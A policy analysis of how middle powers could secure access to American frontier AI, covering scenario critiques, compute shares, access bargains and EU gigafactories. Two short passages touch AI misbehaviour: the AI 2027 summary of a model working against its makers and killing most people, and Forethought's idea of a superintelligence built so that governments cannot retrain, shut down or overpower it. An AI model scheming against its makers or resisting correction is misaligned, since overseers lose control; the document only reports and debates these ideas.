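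The scenario's own plot shows how hard this would be. Of the eight countries proposed for the coalition, five (the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea) are in the top tier by 2029. They would have to risk losing their unrestricted access to help France, Germany and probably Norway. A coalition formed before the tiers existed would not face this problem, which fits Dubois's remark that the time for useful action ended somewhere between 2025 and 2027. But Japan and South Korea refuse the Dutch in 2028, a year before the tiers exist, because they need American soldiers, so meeting earlier would not have changed their answer.

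### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly attacked the data centre proposals. Von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, points out that American providers already control 70% of Europe's cloud market and that the proposals would deepen the dependence the scenario warns about. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that the plan would create a false sense of security. Juijn replied that few European companies can build data centres on this scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its soil.

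The threat to switch off the data centres is real, but carrying it out would hit European companies first, because the data centres are meant mainly to give European customers enough capacity. It would badly hurt the American developers only if they also relied on the same data centres for their own research or for customers elsewhere, and a developer that feared a shutdown would avoid relying on them in this way.

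Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, wrote the most thorough critique. Kaltheuner argues that the scenario's plot refutes the hope for guaranteed access. In the scenario, Washington halves Europe's supply in 2029 as a routine decision under scarcity, and a guarantee that holds only while it requires no sacrifice from Washington is worthless. Juijn's reply about electricity partly answers this objection, because it relies on a threat rather than an American promise.

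Kaltheuner also objects that the coalition would pool the bargaining power of countries that the first recommendation turns into rivals. Chips are scarce, so every gigawatt of compute that Europe attracts is one that Canada or Japan does not get. The objection is strong when it comes to hosting data centres, but it applies less to chokepoints. Japan loses nothing as a photoresist supplier when the Netherlands sells more lithography machines, and additional chip factories would buy from both.

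Kaltheuner also lists five premises that must all hold: AI spreads through the economy within years, the leading models stay clearly ahead, they enrich the companies that own them, they enrich the countries that use them, and Europe can succeed in robotics. Open-weight models could undermine several of these, so Kaltheuner sees the joint American and Chinese ban on them as a plot device. Beijing uses open models to spread its technology abroad and would be giving up its best competitive tool, and no government can recall models that people have already downloaded. Without the ban, Europeans in 2029 can run a Chinese or adapted open model when Washington halves their supply. They would still need chips, but their loss would be limited to the difference in quality between the open model and the American one.

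In Kaltheuner's view, policymakers can err by ignoring a real danger, or by spending billions and suspending ordinary democratic procedure for a danger that never arrives. The scenario depicts only the first error.

Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response*, objects mainly that the scenario's assumptions are embedded in a gripping story, where readers may not notice them. Weiler, who studies foreign policy under uncertainty, sketches equally plausible alternatives, including one in which Europe sacrifices its standards to a data-centre boom that does little to limit American power. A commenter compared the story to a fire alarm, which has a different purpose from a fire-safety report, and said it had prompted more debate about European strategy. Weiler largely accepted the comparison but noted that the epilogue leaves readers certain about what Europe should have done. This criticism is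 fair, since Dubois ends by insisting that Europe could have avoided its fate and didn't try.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, told Schaefer that copying the American model would be unsafe. The scenario's *About* page says there is a serious chance that AI goes badly wrong, possibly to the point of human extinction, but that the scenario leaves most of this out because Europe can reduce such risks only if it has some power. Uuk's concern still stands, because a large European build-out could itself speed up the AI race.

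### Other scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives middle powers almost nothing to do. China steals a leading model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and the two countries race to automate AI research. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. American allies discover that Washington has been showing them outdated models. European leaders call for a pause, and India and Israel join them. A committee of American officials and company executives then votes on whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into two endings. In one, AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other the Americans regain control and reach a deal with China. The calls for a pause have no visible effect on either ending.

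In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. It recommends a plan, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the core of the plan is a joint system of AI regulation.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an agreement that would start with the United States and China and bring in middle powers later, eventually including every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all could check on one another. This is feasible because about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments can declare.

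Kokotajlo's group also wants the deal to be reversible, so that if it broke down, each side could destroy the compute the other had added since signing. One way is to put new data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Canada's role is to provide the site. It would need a good reason to accept data centres placed there partly so that a rival could destroy them, and its consent would be worth something to both superpowers.

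Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's writers individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance, and that they see a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. The same objection applies to supply-chain states. Plan A needs them, since a country outside the agreement could keep selling machines or memory to anyone who wanted to cheat, but they join after the two superpowers have set the terms.

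The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five scenarios. In one, investors grow reluctant to fund giant data centres, and European governments see a chance to catch up. With public money and private funds from the Middle East, one member state moves ahead of the rest, and by the end of the year its best company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. In a 2025 scenario by Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, Europe has adopted American AI wholesale by 2029. Politicians propose special taxes to stem the outflow of money, but President Trump blocks them by threatening to leave NATO. Countries that sided with China are even worse off.

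| Scenario | Who decides the outcome | Does a middle power's choice change it? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A committee of US officials and company executives, with China as the rival | No. Allies demand a pause without effect |
| *Europe 2031* | Mostly Washington, with pressure from Beijing | Possibly. Three governments refuse the first offer for ASML, and the final decision stays open |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | The US and Chinese governments | Only later, when supply-chain states join |
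| Centre for Future Generations, one of five | Investors who stop funding giant data centres | Yes. One EU member invests and nearly catches up |
| Clingendael | Washington | No. Europe drops its taxes under threat |

### Missing countries and the two-actor habit

In 2023 the British Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030 to help officials test policies. They treat world politics as one of several outside conditions, along with factors such as how capable and how safe the models become, so British choices do not drive the plots. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has written AI scenarios for national security planners. Europe 2031 has reached Japan, where the magazine FACTA (2026) presented it as a prophecy of Europe's defeat. The article dwells on Europe's place in the second tier, although Japanese readers might have more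 reason to ask what Tokyo did to reach the first.

Neither *AI 2027* nor *Europe 2031* follows a government in Seoul, Tokyo, New Delhi or Taipei as it decides what to do with its own assets. South Korea is the most striking gap, because a stop to its memory exports would hurt much sooner than a Dutch ban on new machines, especially during a shortage like the one *Europe 2031* describes for 2028 and 2029. A Korean author would have to weigh that power against the threat from North Korea's army and South Korea's reliance on American troops to help deter it. India does not appear in *Europe 2031*, but it would probably fall into the middle tier, where its companies and Germany's would compete for the same 25%.

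Commentators have offered two main reasons why such stories keep returning to Washington and Beijing. A commenter on Weiler's essay, pmanen, blames the idea of a race. A race has a single ranking, so market access, skilled people and industrial capacity matter only if they raise a country's rank. The commenter notes that ASML, the one supplier both rivals need, appears at the end of *Europe 2031* as something for Washington to seize. Orlowski, writing from Singapore in *Running the Wrong Race*, argues that *Europe 2031* adopts Silicon Valley's belief in one inevitable line of progress. Orlowski adds that it views Europe through Paris, Berlin and Brussels, and so overlooks what Estonia or the Nordic countries could contribute.

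The race explains why being behind looks like ruin in these stories, but not why the Dutch fail in 2028. They fail because Japan and South Korea need American protection and EU members fear retaliation, and both would be true even if AI progress had no finish line. Orlowski's explanation has a similar problem with Clingendael's scenario, which mocks American AI but still leaves the decision in Washington.

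The distribution of compute is a more obvious cause. Juijn and colleagues put about 80% of compute in the United States and 5% in Europe, and a writer who asks who will build superintelligence naturally focuses on the countries with the most data centres. But the location of compute shows only who can train the models, not who supplies the chips.

The pace of the scenarios explains more of the pattern. In *AI 2027* the decisive events take a few months, too little time for a ban on new EUV machines to have much effect. When Kokotajlo's group extended the timeline to 2040, countries with part of the chip supply chain gained a place in the agreement. In the scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European company almost catches up once money for giant data centres becomes scarce.

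Fast timelines are a weaker reason for scenarios to leave out Korean memory, Taiwanese packaging or the servicing of EUV machines, because a stoppage in any of these would do damage sooner. But in a crisis as short as the one in *AI 2027*, even a Korean memory cutoff could only delay the next model and would not shut down the one that caused the alarm.

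## Trading supplies and support for access to AI

If withholding supplies can only delay the next American model, a middle power may gain more by trading them for access. Under such a deal, it would keep shipping machines, memory or other goods, and perhaps offer sites for data centres, in return for guaranteed use of American frontier models.

The case for bargaining rests partly on the cost of competing. Leicht estimates that a joint frontier lab would cost about $500 billion over four years, and it would still need American chips. American developers want foreign customers and places to build, and the US government wants allies against China. In ordinary times, the American side therefore already has reasons to sell the access that a middle power is seeking.

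### Leicht's roadmap

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* (January 2025), Leicht argued that a middle power needs both an economic contribution and strategic leverage. The economic contribution is a sector that uses AI profitably or makes something AI depends on. It gives developers a commercial reason to offer their full range of products in the country, despite the cost of local rules and translation, and it gives the country a share of the growth.

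Growth from AI does not guarantee leverage. Leicht compares the risk to the fate of the handloom weavers, who did well when machines made yarn cheap, until the power loom arrived. A country could likewise prosper for some years on cheap AI and still own nothing that AI sellers need.

Strategic leverage matters once governments start treating AI as a weapon, because a state-run project might refuse to sell its best models at any price. Leicht notes that even close allies found it hard to get nuclear technology from the United States.

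Leicht advises countries to specialise in whatever becomes scarce when intelligence becomes cheap, and to buy only enough compute to run crucial services at home. Besides lithography and chip fabrication, the examples of specialisation are robotics in South Korea and Japan, unusual data in Israel and Singapore, and factories in Germany and Japan.

Washington would trade access to AI for allies' supplies and support because AI multiplies the value of existing industry, and allies add to that industry. Suppose China had twice the industrial capacity of the United States. To match China's output, the United States would need AI that made each factory twice as productive as Chinese AI does. If allies added capacity equal to half of America's, American AI would only have to make each factory 1.33 times as productive as Chinese AI does (2 ÷ 1.5).

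The roadmap's obvious weakness is that AI could also help the United States build its own factories. Leicht replied that a country absorbed in an AI race would not also outpace all its allies in industry. In a June 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht conceded that the US would still hold more leverage and would have an incentive to bring manufacturing home. Unlike most AI strategies, the roadmap would leave a country that follows it with better industry even if AI disappoints.

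By December 2025, Leicht was arguing in *Forging a Pax Silica* that shared values had proved too weak to hold the Western alliance together and that mutual dependence would last longer. The title refers to an American supply-chain alliance, which added Gulf partners such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in early January 2026 (Kara, 2026, *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'*). The June 2026 cut-off is a problem for this view, because South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands lost access along with everyone else, even though they all make things that American AI companies cannot do without. But none of them had an agreement that tied its supplies to access, so the episode shows that dependence alone gives little protection, but not whether a deal would give more.

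### What each side would give

Speed is the most valuable thing a host country can offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a year's delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A government that can promise land, permits and a grid connection quickly can therefore attract developers even if its power is expensive. It can also promise to keep exporting chips or chipmaking machines, to buy AI services for its own ministries, or to open up industrial data that American developers cannot collect at home.

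In return, Leicht wants commercial parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States must also be on sale in the host country. A careful host would also ask for a reserved amount of inference, since the right to buy is of little use if the seller has run out of compute. It might want its banks and power companies to get models like Mythos as early as their American counterparts do.

Parity now looks less valuable. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A right to equal treatment would not give foreign customers access to a model that nobody in the United States can buy.

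Some people outside the labs defend holding models back. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacks one such proposal, by Scott Alexander. Under it, careful companies would race ahead, work on the safety of their models, and release them just before less careful rivals caught up. A foreign customer would wait about as long as the company's lead lasted, which could be a few months, while the company could use the model to do research and build its successor.

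A host can partly guard against this by defining parity by use instead of sale, so that if an American agency, bank or testing body gets a model, its counterpart in the host country gets it too. Such a clause would have covered Britain's AI Security Institute when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. It would not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use, and a host has no obvious way to demand access to such a model.

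### Who enforces the deal

Leicht prefers deals with companies to treaties with Washington, because a quarrel over tariffs or defence could wreck a treaty. A company with billions of dollars in foreign data centres would have its own reasons to lobby for an exemption if Washington tried to cut off the host country's access.

But a private contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law. Anthropic complied with Lutnick's letter in June, even though this meant withdrawing a new product from all its customers. After a cut-off, lobbying can shorten it or win an exemption, but the first exemptions in June went to American organisations.

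Grimm's *Building liberal compute* argues that the United States would find it harder to cut Europe off if several AI companies ran clusters there at once. This arrangement would protect against a dispute like the one in June, which concerned a single company's models, but less well against a rule that covered all American providers. Hosts would also take on a new risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that AI data centres may attract adversaries who want to hurt a rival.

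The host's strongest means of enforcement is the one Juijn pointed to, its control of the electricity supply.

### How much compute would have to sit abroad

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a threat to cut the power would work. Lab A, an American developer, earns $100 billion a year from its compute, or $1 billion per percentage point. A share *s* of that compute is in a host country. The US government expects to gain $15 billion from cutting the host off, for instance by extracting trade concessions. The host would respond by switching off the data centres, and Lab A would need 18 months to replace them.

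The shutdown would cost Lab A $100 billion × 1.5 × *s*, or $150*s* billion. A cut-off stops being worthwhile when this loss exceeds $15 billion, which means the host has more than 10% of Lab A's compute.

The strength of the host's threat depends on who uses the hosted compute. Suppose the host's own customers use 4% of Lab A's total compute. If compute is scarce, Lab A can sell that 4% to someone else after the cut-off, so it loses only what the host switches off. If compute is plentiful, Lab A loses 4% of its revenue anyway, and switching off that much hosted compute adds nothing to the threat because it would have stood idle.

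More generally, the break-even share is G ÷ (p × w × V × T), where G is the gain from the cut-off, p is the probability that the host switches off the power, w is the weight Washington gives to the company's losses, V is the yearly value of the compute, and T is the number of years needed to replace it. The table changes one or two of these at a time. Compute is scarce in every case.

| Change to the example | Share of Lab A's compute the host needs |
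|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The host has only a 50% chance of acting | 20% |
| Lab A replaces the compute in six months | 30% |
| Washington counts only a quarter of Lab A's losses | 40% |
| Washington fears a security threat and values the cut-off at $60 billion | 40% |
| 50% chance of acting, and a quarter of the losses count | 80% |

Europe now has 5% of the world's AI compute, which would not be enough in any row. Juijn and colleagues hope to raise that to 15% by 2031, which would pass the first test only if American developers placed the same share of their own compute there and all the European hosts acted together.

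Company lobbying would affect the weight w, since a developer with more to lose abroad would press Washington harder. The size of G is the more serious problem, because officials who believe that a model endangers national security, as they did in June, may accept almost any commercial loss. Hosted compute is therefore a better deterrent against a government that wants concessions than against one that is frightened. A country that could also stop memory supplies or machine servicing would need to host less compute.

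### The G7's "trusted partners"

The nearest thing to a government-level access deal so far was a proposal discussed at the Evian summit, four days after the cut-off. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that a limited number of trusted partners might be exempted from the ban on foreign nationals. Delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One argument for it, according to the Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, was that G7 countries could use the models to strengthen their cybersecurity against rivals such as China.

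One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. A government could negotiate for all its citizens if countries were the partners, but if companies were, Washington could approve a French aircraft maker and turn down a French hospital, and the French government would have little to negotiate. In either case, Lutnick would be granting exemptions from his own order, and he could presumably withdraw them the same way.

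The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch on the last day of the G7 summit, along with the heads of smaller developers such as Cohere, Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Carney had said shortly before that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and earlier in the month Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

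The summit ended with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, noted that the G7 has no formal powers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have linked financial systems, so both benefit if people can safely use the best models. Her argument relies on the mutual dependence that Leicht describes, but it does not include a threat.

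The diplomats did not describe partners giving anything in return for their status, so the arrangement was closer to a favour than a trade. Lutnick withdrew the controls two weeks later, so the partners no longer needed an exemption. A government that wanted a lasting arrangement would have had to negotiate terms for the next ban after this one had ended, when everyone was under much less pressure.

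### Industrial data and the charge of vassalage

Leicht returned to Europe's factories in a later essay, *Alliance Engine*. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra summarises and attacks it in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), so her account may be ungenerous. According to Caffarra, Leicht used to be sceptical of Europe's enthusiasm for industrial AI but now sees some value in it, because European manufacturers have data and expertise that American labs lack, and the labs have the models. Leicht therefore wants governments to encourage joint ventures between the two, subsidise them and relax the rules on industrial data. Once factory and model depend on each other, the argument goes, neither side could drop the other without serious harm to itself. Caffarra also reports that Leicht accepts that hosting foreign data centres is not a geopolitical strategy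 by itself.

Caffarra objects that the essay leaves out who captures the value. American companies already dominate European cloud computing, which she describes as a first round that Europe lost. Connecting factories to American models would extend that dependence to the factory floor. She calls the result "vassalage with a bow on top" and thinks no contract can prevent it, because whoever controls the combined system will set the terms.

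This criticism is strongest for data. A manufacturer that hands over ten years of production records cannot take them back, while the lab can raise its price or withdraw its model at any time. A joint venture would start out balanced, but the lab would gain bargaining power as its models absorbed the manufacturer's knowledge. Exclusive partnerships would not fix this, because if one ended, the lab would lose one line of business, while the manufacturer might lose its production system.

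The criticism is less convincing about who earns the money. Forethought, a British research organisation that studies the arrival of superintelligence, points out that companies selling general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the value they create. Most of it goes to those who have the other things needed to use the technology, such as factories, skilled workers and trusted brands. Competition between labs selling similar models would also push prices down. Whether this applies to a machine maker in Stuttgart depends mainly on whether it can switch AI models without rebuilding its production line.

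A country could therefore trade what Leicht recommends while heeding Caffarra's warning about how to trade it. The data would stay in the factory, the lab would pay for each use, and the manufacturer would keep the right and the technical ability to switch providers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* lists this portability among the conditions that keep dependence from becoming subordination, and likewise identifies physical and industrial AI as the most realistic opening. It also notes China's strength in this area and advises competing where buyers care more about security and reliability than about cost.

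Caffarra would rather see Europe build its own AI stack, from compute upwards, and rejects the label "middle power" as a way of making Europe feel inferior. Her objection to the label is reasonable given the size of the EU's economy. But building a stack takes years, and European manufacturers will be choosing models in the meantime. They need a way to buy American AI now without making a later European one useless.

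### Forethought's first stage: staying useful

Forethought's plan, written in the spring of 2026, starts from a harsher forecast than Leicht's. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence on American soil, after which the United States might produce as much as 99% of the world's output. The plan recommends that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and secure continued access to AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

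Forethought lists several ways to secure access to AI, beginning with data centres and adoption. The more a country uses American AI, the more a cut-off would cost the companies that sell it. But wider use also makes the country more vulnerable to a cut-off, and is a much weaker deterrent when compute is scarce.

Once the leading AI developers are publicly traded, middle powers could buy very large stakes in them in return for guaranteed access. Ordinary shares give no claim on a company's products, so the guarantee would need a separate contract, which would be as vulnerable to a US government order as any other. Middle powers could also support American foreign policy, which would give the US government a reason to keep them strong.

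The most radical proposal is to make turning to China a credible option. Forethought argues that a country with no alternative to the United States can only plead for access, so it should be ready to send its chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington denies it access and Beijing does not. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

A threat to turn to China is least credible from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which have the most to sell but need American protection, partly against China itself. American export law might block their sales to China anyway. France or Brazil could turn to Chinese models at less risk, but neither has a chokepoint to offer Beijing.

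China may also be less willing to share AI than the plan assumes. In October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

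Under these rules a middle power could still rent Chinese models over the internet and run open-weight ones, but it might need a licence to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data centres. A defence ministry would want to run the model that way, since the alternative is to send its questions to servers in China. The draft therefore leaves the fallback mostly intact for civilian use and weakens it for national security, where Forethought thinks the need is greatest. Beijing could grant a licence to a country that sold it lithography machines, but the country would then be negotiating for access with a second great power.

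A country can gain something from China without switching sides. If its companies can move ordinary work to a Chinese or open model within weeks, an American cut-off hurts them less, so the US government gains less by threatening one.

### Kill switches

Forethought also considers the possibility that the United States honours a deal only until it has superintelligence and no longer needs its allies. Its answer, which it credits to the AI Futures Project, is a kill switch that would let the allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. One variation would put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in orbit.

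Forethought proposes this only for a late stage, when governments have understood how much is at stake. Even then, the United States would have to agree, while it could still refuse, to let foreign governments hold a weapon against its most valuable industry. A host country that controls the power supply already has a mild version of the same switch. It has a legal right to cut the power and would not need to commit an act of war, but this would affect only the compute on its own territory.

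### Forethought's second stage: superintelligence that refuses

If the first stage fails and the United States is heading for total dominance, Forethought wants middle powers to ask first for a pause in AI development. It expects Washington to refuse if the technical risk looks low. It says middle powers should also demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still use it to grow as rich as it liked. A more ambitious version of this demand would also have the system trained to keep access to frontier AI equal for everyone.

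Forethought argues optimistically that the United States would lose little from this, because ruling other countries is not an important American goal. By giving up that option, the US would gain economic cooperation and safer data centres, and would avoid nuclear threats from states that feared for their existence. This is one reason the plan recommends that middle powers with nuclear weapons keep the ability to strike back after an attack.

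The pessimistic argument, which the plan's author also makes, is that a real commitment would require handing power to AI permanently, because the government could otherwise retrain the system, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb the data centres it runs on. American voters might think it insane to make sure that none of these would work. Other countries would also struggle to check the promise. Besides inspecting how the model was trained, they would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could still overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

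The author therefore expects a gradual handover at best, with no clear point after which humans could not take back control. A middle power would thus find it hard to know when it has received what it was promised. A threat to stop supplying chips works best before the commitment exists, but the commitment would become reliable only late in the process, when the United States needs those chips least.

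For this reason Forethought wants middle powers to start pressing for smaller things now. They could demand to see the written rules for how AI systems used by the US government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These requests are modest enough to raise alongside an ordinary access deal, and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

The author, who lives in Britain and admits to bias, is also unsure whether stronger middle powers would be good for the world. If more democracies had real power, the American political system could fail without democracy failing everywhere, and these democracies could press both superpowers to slow down. But more powerful states could also mean more wars, fiercer competition to build dangerous technologies and less control over weapons such as engineered diseases. Persuading middle powers to take superintelligence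 seriously might also bring it closer.

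## Pooling public computing power

Middle powers that do not want to depend on a bargain with Washington could pool the computing power on their territory, which might let them train or run models that none of them could manage alone. The benefit would depend on how much computing power they host and how much of it their governments control.

### Who has the compute

American firms had nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, China 15% and Europe 5%, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website. The post accompanies a blueprint for joint AI development by researchers at Oxford and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), uses almost the same numbers. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, Juijn and colleagues start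 from the AI Futures Project's assumption that the United States has 87% in 2026, China 11% and everyone else 2%. They think 2% is too low, because their own list of data centres puts Europe alone at 5%.

| Estimate | Unit | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, 2025 | Chip performance | Nearly 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 2025 | Large AI clusters | About 75% | 14% | Under 5% (EU only) |
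| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Electrical power | 87% | 11% | Part of the remaining 2% |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | Electrical power | About 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Europe 2031, forecast for 2031 | Electrical power | About 70% | 15% | Just under 5% |

The 80% American share in the *Europe 2031* story is roughly what these corrections give. If China has 11% and Europe 5%, 84% remains, so an American share of 80% would leave 4% for places such as the Gulf, Japan and Canada.

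The choice of unit matters most for China. Some analysts measure compute in gigawatts, the power that the chips draw, and others in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's compute at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The OECD post also uses H100-equivalents, which makes its 15% figure harder to explain.

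The gap is probably due to the different samples. The 15% matches a 2025 survey by the research group Epoch AI, which covered only the large clusters it could identify and estimated that these made up 10–20% of the world total. Juijn and colleagues compared their figure with a later Epoch dataset on who owns the chips. The results also depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden would count as European by location even though an American company owns it.

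Ownership matters more for a government that wants to pool compute. Juijn and colleagues expect European AI data centres to reach about 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and companies own nearly all of them. The most powerful machine that European governments own, Jupiter in Jülich, Germany, draws roughly 17 megawatts, less than 1% of that total.

### How a shared supercomputer works

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers with national governments. One of these, Jupiter, cost about €500 million. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. Jupiter has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s and was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's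 strong position in global rankings* (2026). A French machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

The funders divide a machine's time roughly in proportion to what they paid. EuroHPC JU allocates the European share through regular calls, in which scientists and companies describe a project and request processor hours. Successful applicants submit their jobs to a queue, and software schedules them alongside other users' jobs. Nineteen AI factories, which are service centres attached to the supercomputers, also give start-ups and small companies free, customised support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

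This system works well for climate models, drug research and AI models of modest size, because each team needs only part of the machine and hundreds can share it. But a very large training run needs most of the machine without interruption. The developer spreads the model over thousands of processors, which must exchange results after each of many thousands of steps. If some processors pause for another user's job, the rest have to wait.

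California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a rough calculation, a training run of that size would occupy Jupiter for about 145 days, during which nobody else could use it. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about a third of that in practice, so Jupiter would manage about 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. Other users would be shut out for longer than 145 days, because developers also need compute for experiments before the final run.

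Machines in different countries could share one training run, but the data links between cities are much slower than the cables inside a supercomputer. GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol are studying ways to work around this. In one of these methods, federated learning, each centre trains its own copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the others, so national data stays in its own country. The centres communicate less often, but each must be big enough to train a complete copy.

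### The gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are meant to close part of the gap in size. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for up to seven. Four medium-sized ones must begin with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, about three times Jupiter. Three large ones must begin with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. Each newer processor can do the work of several H100s, so a site could meet the higher target with perhaps 40,000 newer processors.

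Each gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion, and the companies that build it must raise the money themselves. The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once it opens, paying in regular installments over five years. The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them. If national governments pay no more than the EU, public buyers will cover at most 34% of that cost, and private customers will use most of the computing capacity.

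Those customers may include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to rely on less. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the rules let such companies act as anchor customers, whose large contracts make the project viable, and run their share of the capacity outside the sovereignty conditions. The operator must still screen every user, including those who come through an American provider. Open Future, a think tank that promotes open digital resources, suspects that European demand alone would not fill the sites.

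Public buyers mostly get packaged services instead of raw processors. In the medium-sized gigafactories, half of the public buyers' initial computing time goes to platforms for developing and adapting models, and half to ready-made AI services for public offices and small companies. Public buyers can ask for an undivided block of processors for a large training run, but the operator only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis". A government could therefore pay for years of computing time and still have no firm right to the processors it needs to train a large model.

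The gigafactories would also arrive late. All seven together must have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in their opening phase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that a single OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, had 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025. Each chip is worth roughly two and a half H100s, so Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

### Where the plan stood in late 2026

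EuroHPC JU opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, with an original deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was less serious than it looks, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027, because some member states needed more time to get the money through their national budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the large sites stayed at 3 December.

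Agence Europe reported that only Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are taking part in the competition for large sites. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid from outside those countries. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three smaller firms want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as one facility. Under the tender rules, at least one site must eventually have 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself, which limits how thinly the partners can spread the project.

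EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. The first gigafactories would therefore open around the second half of 2028. The EU has committed €1 billion so far. A further €4 billion to expand them to full size depends on its next long-term budget.

### What delay costs

Commercial data centres face delays too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and estimated how long a typical project takes from approval to running chips. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Most of the others took two to three years, including Britain at 34 months. South Korea took 40 months and Germany 42, mainly because of crowded or delayed electricity grids.

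Over its life, the American version of the data centre is worth about $10 billion. Each year of delay reduces that value by about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for losing typical state tax breaks. Computing equipment makes up around 80% of the upfront investment and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

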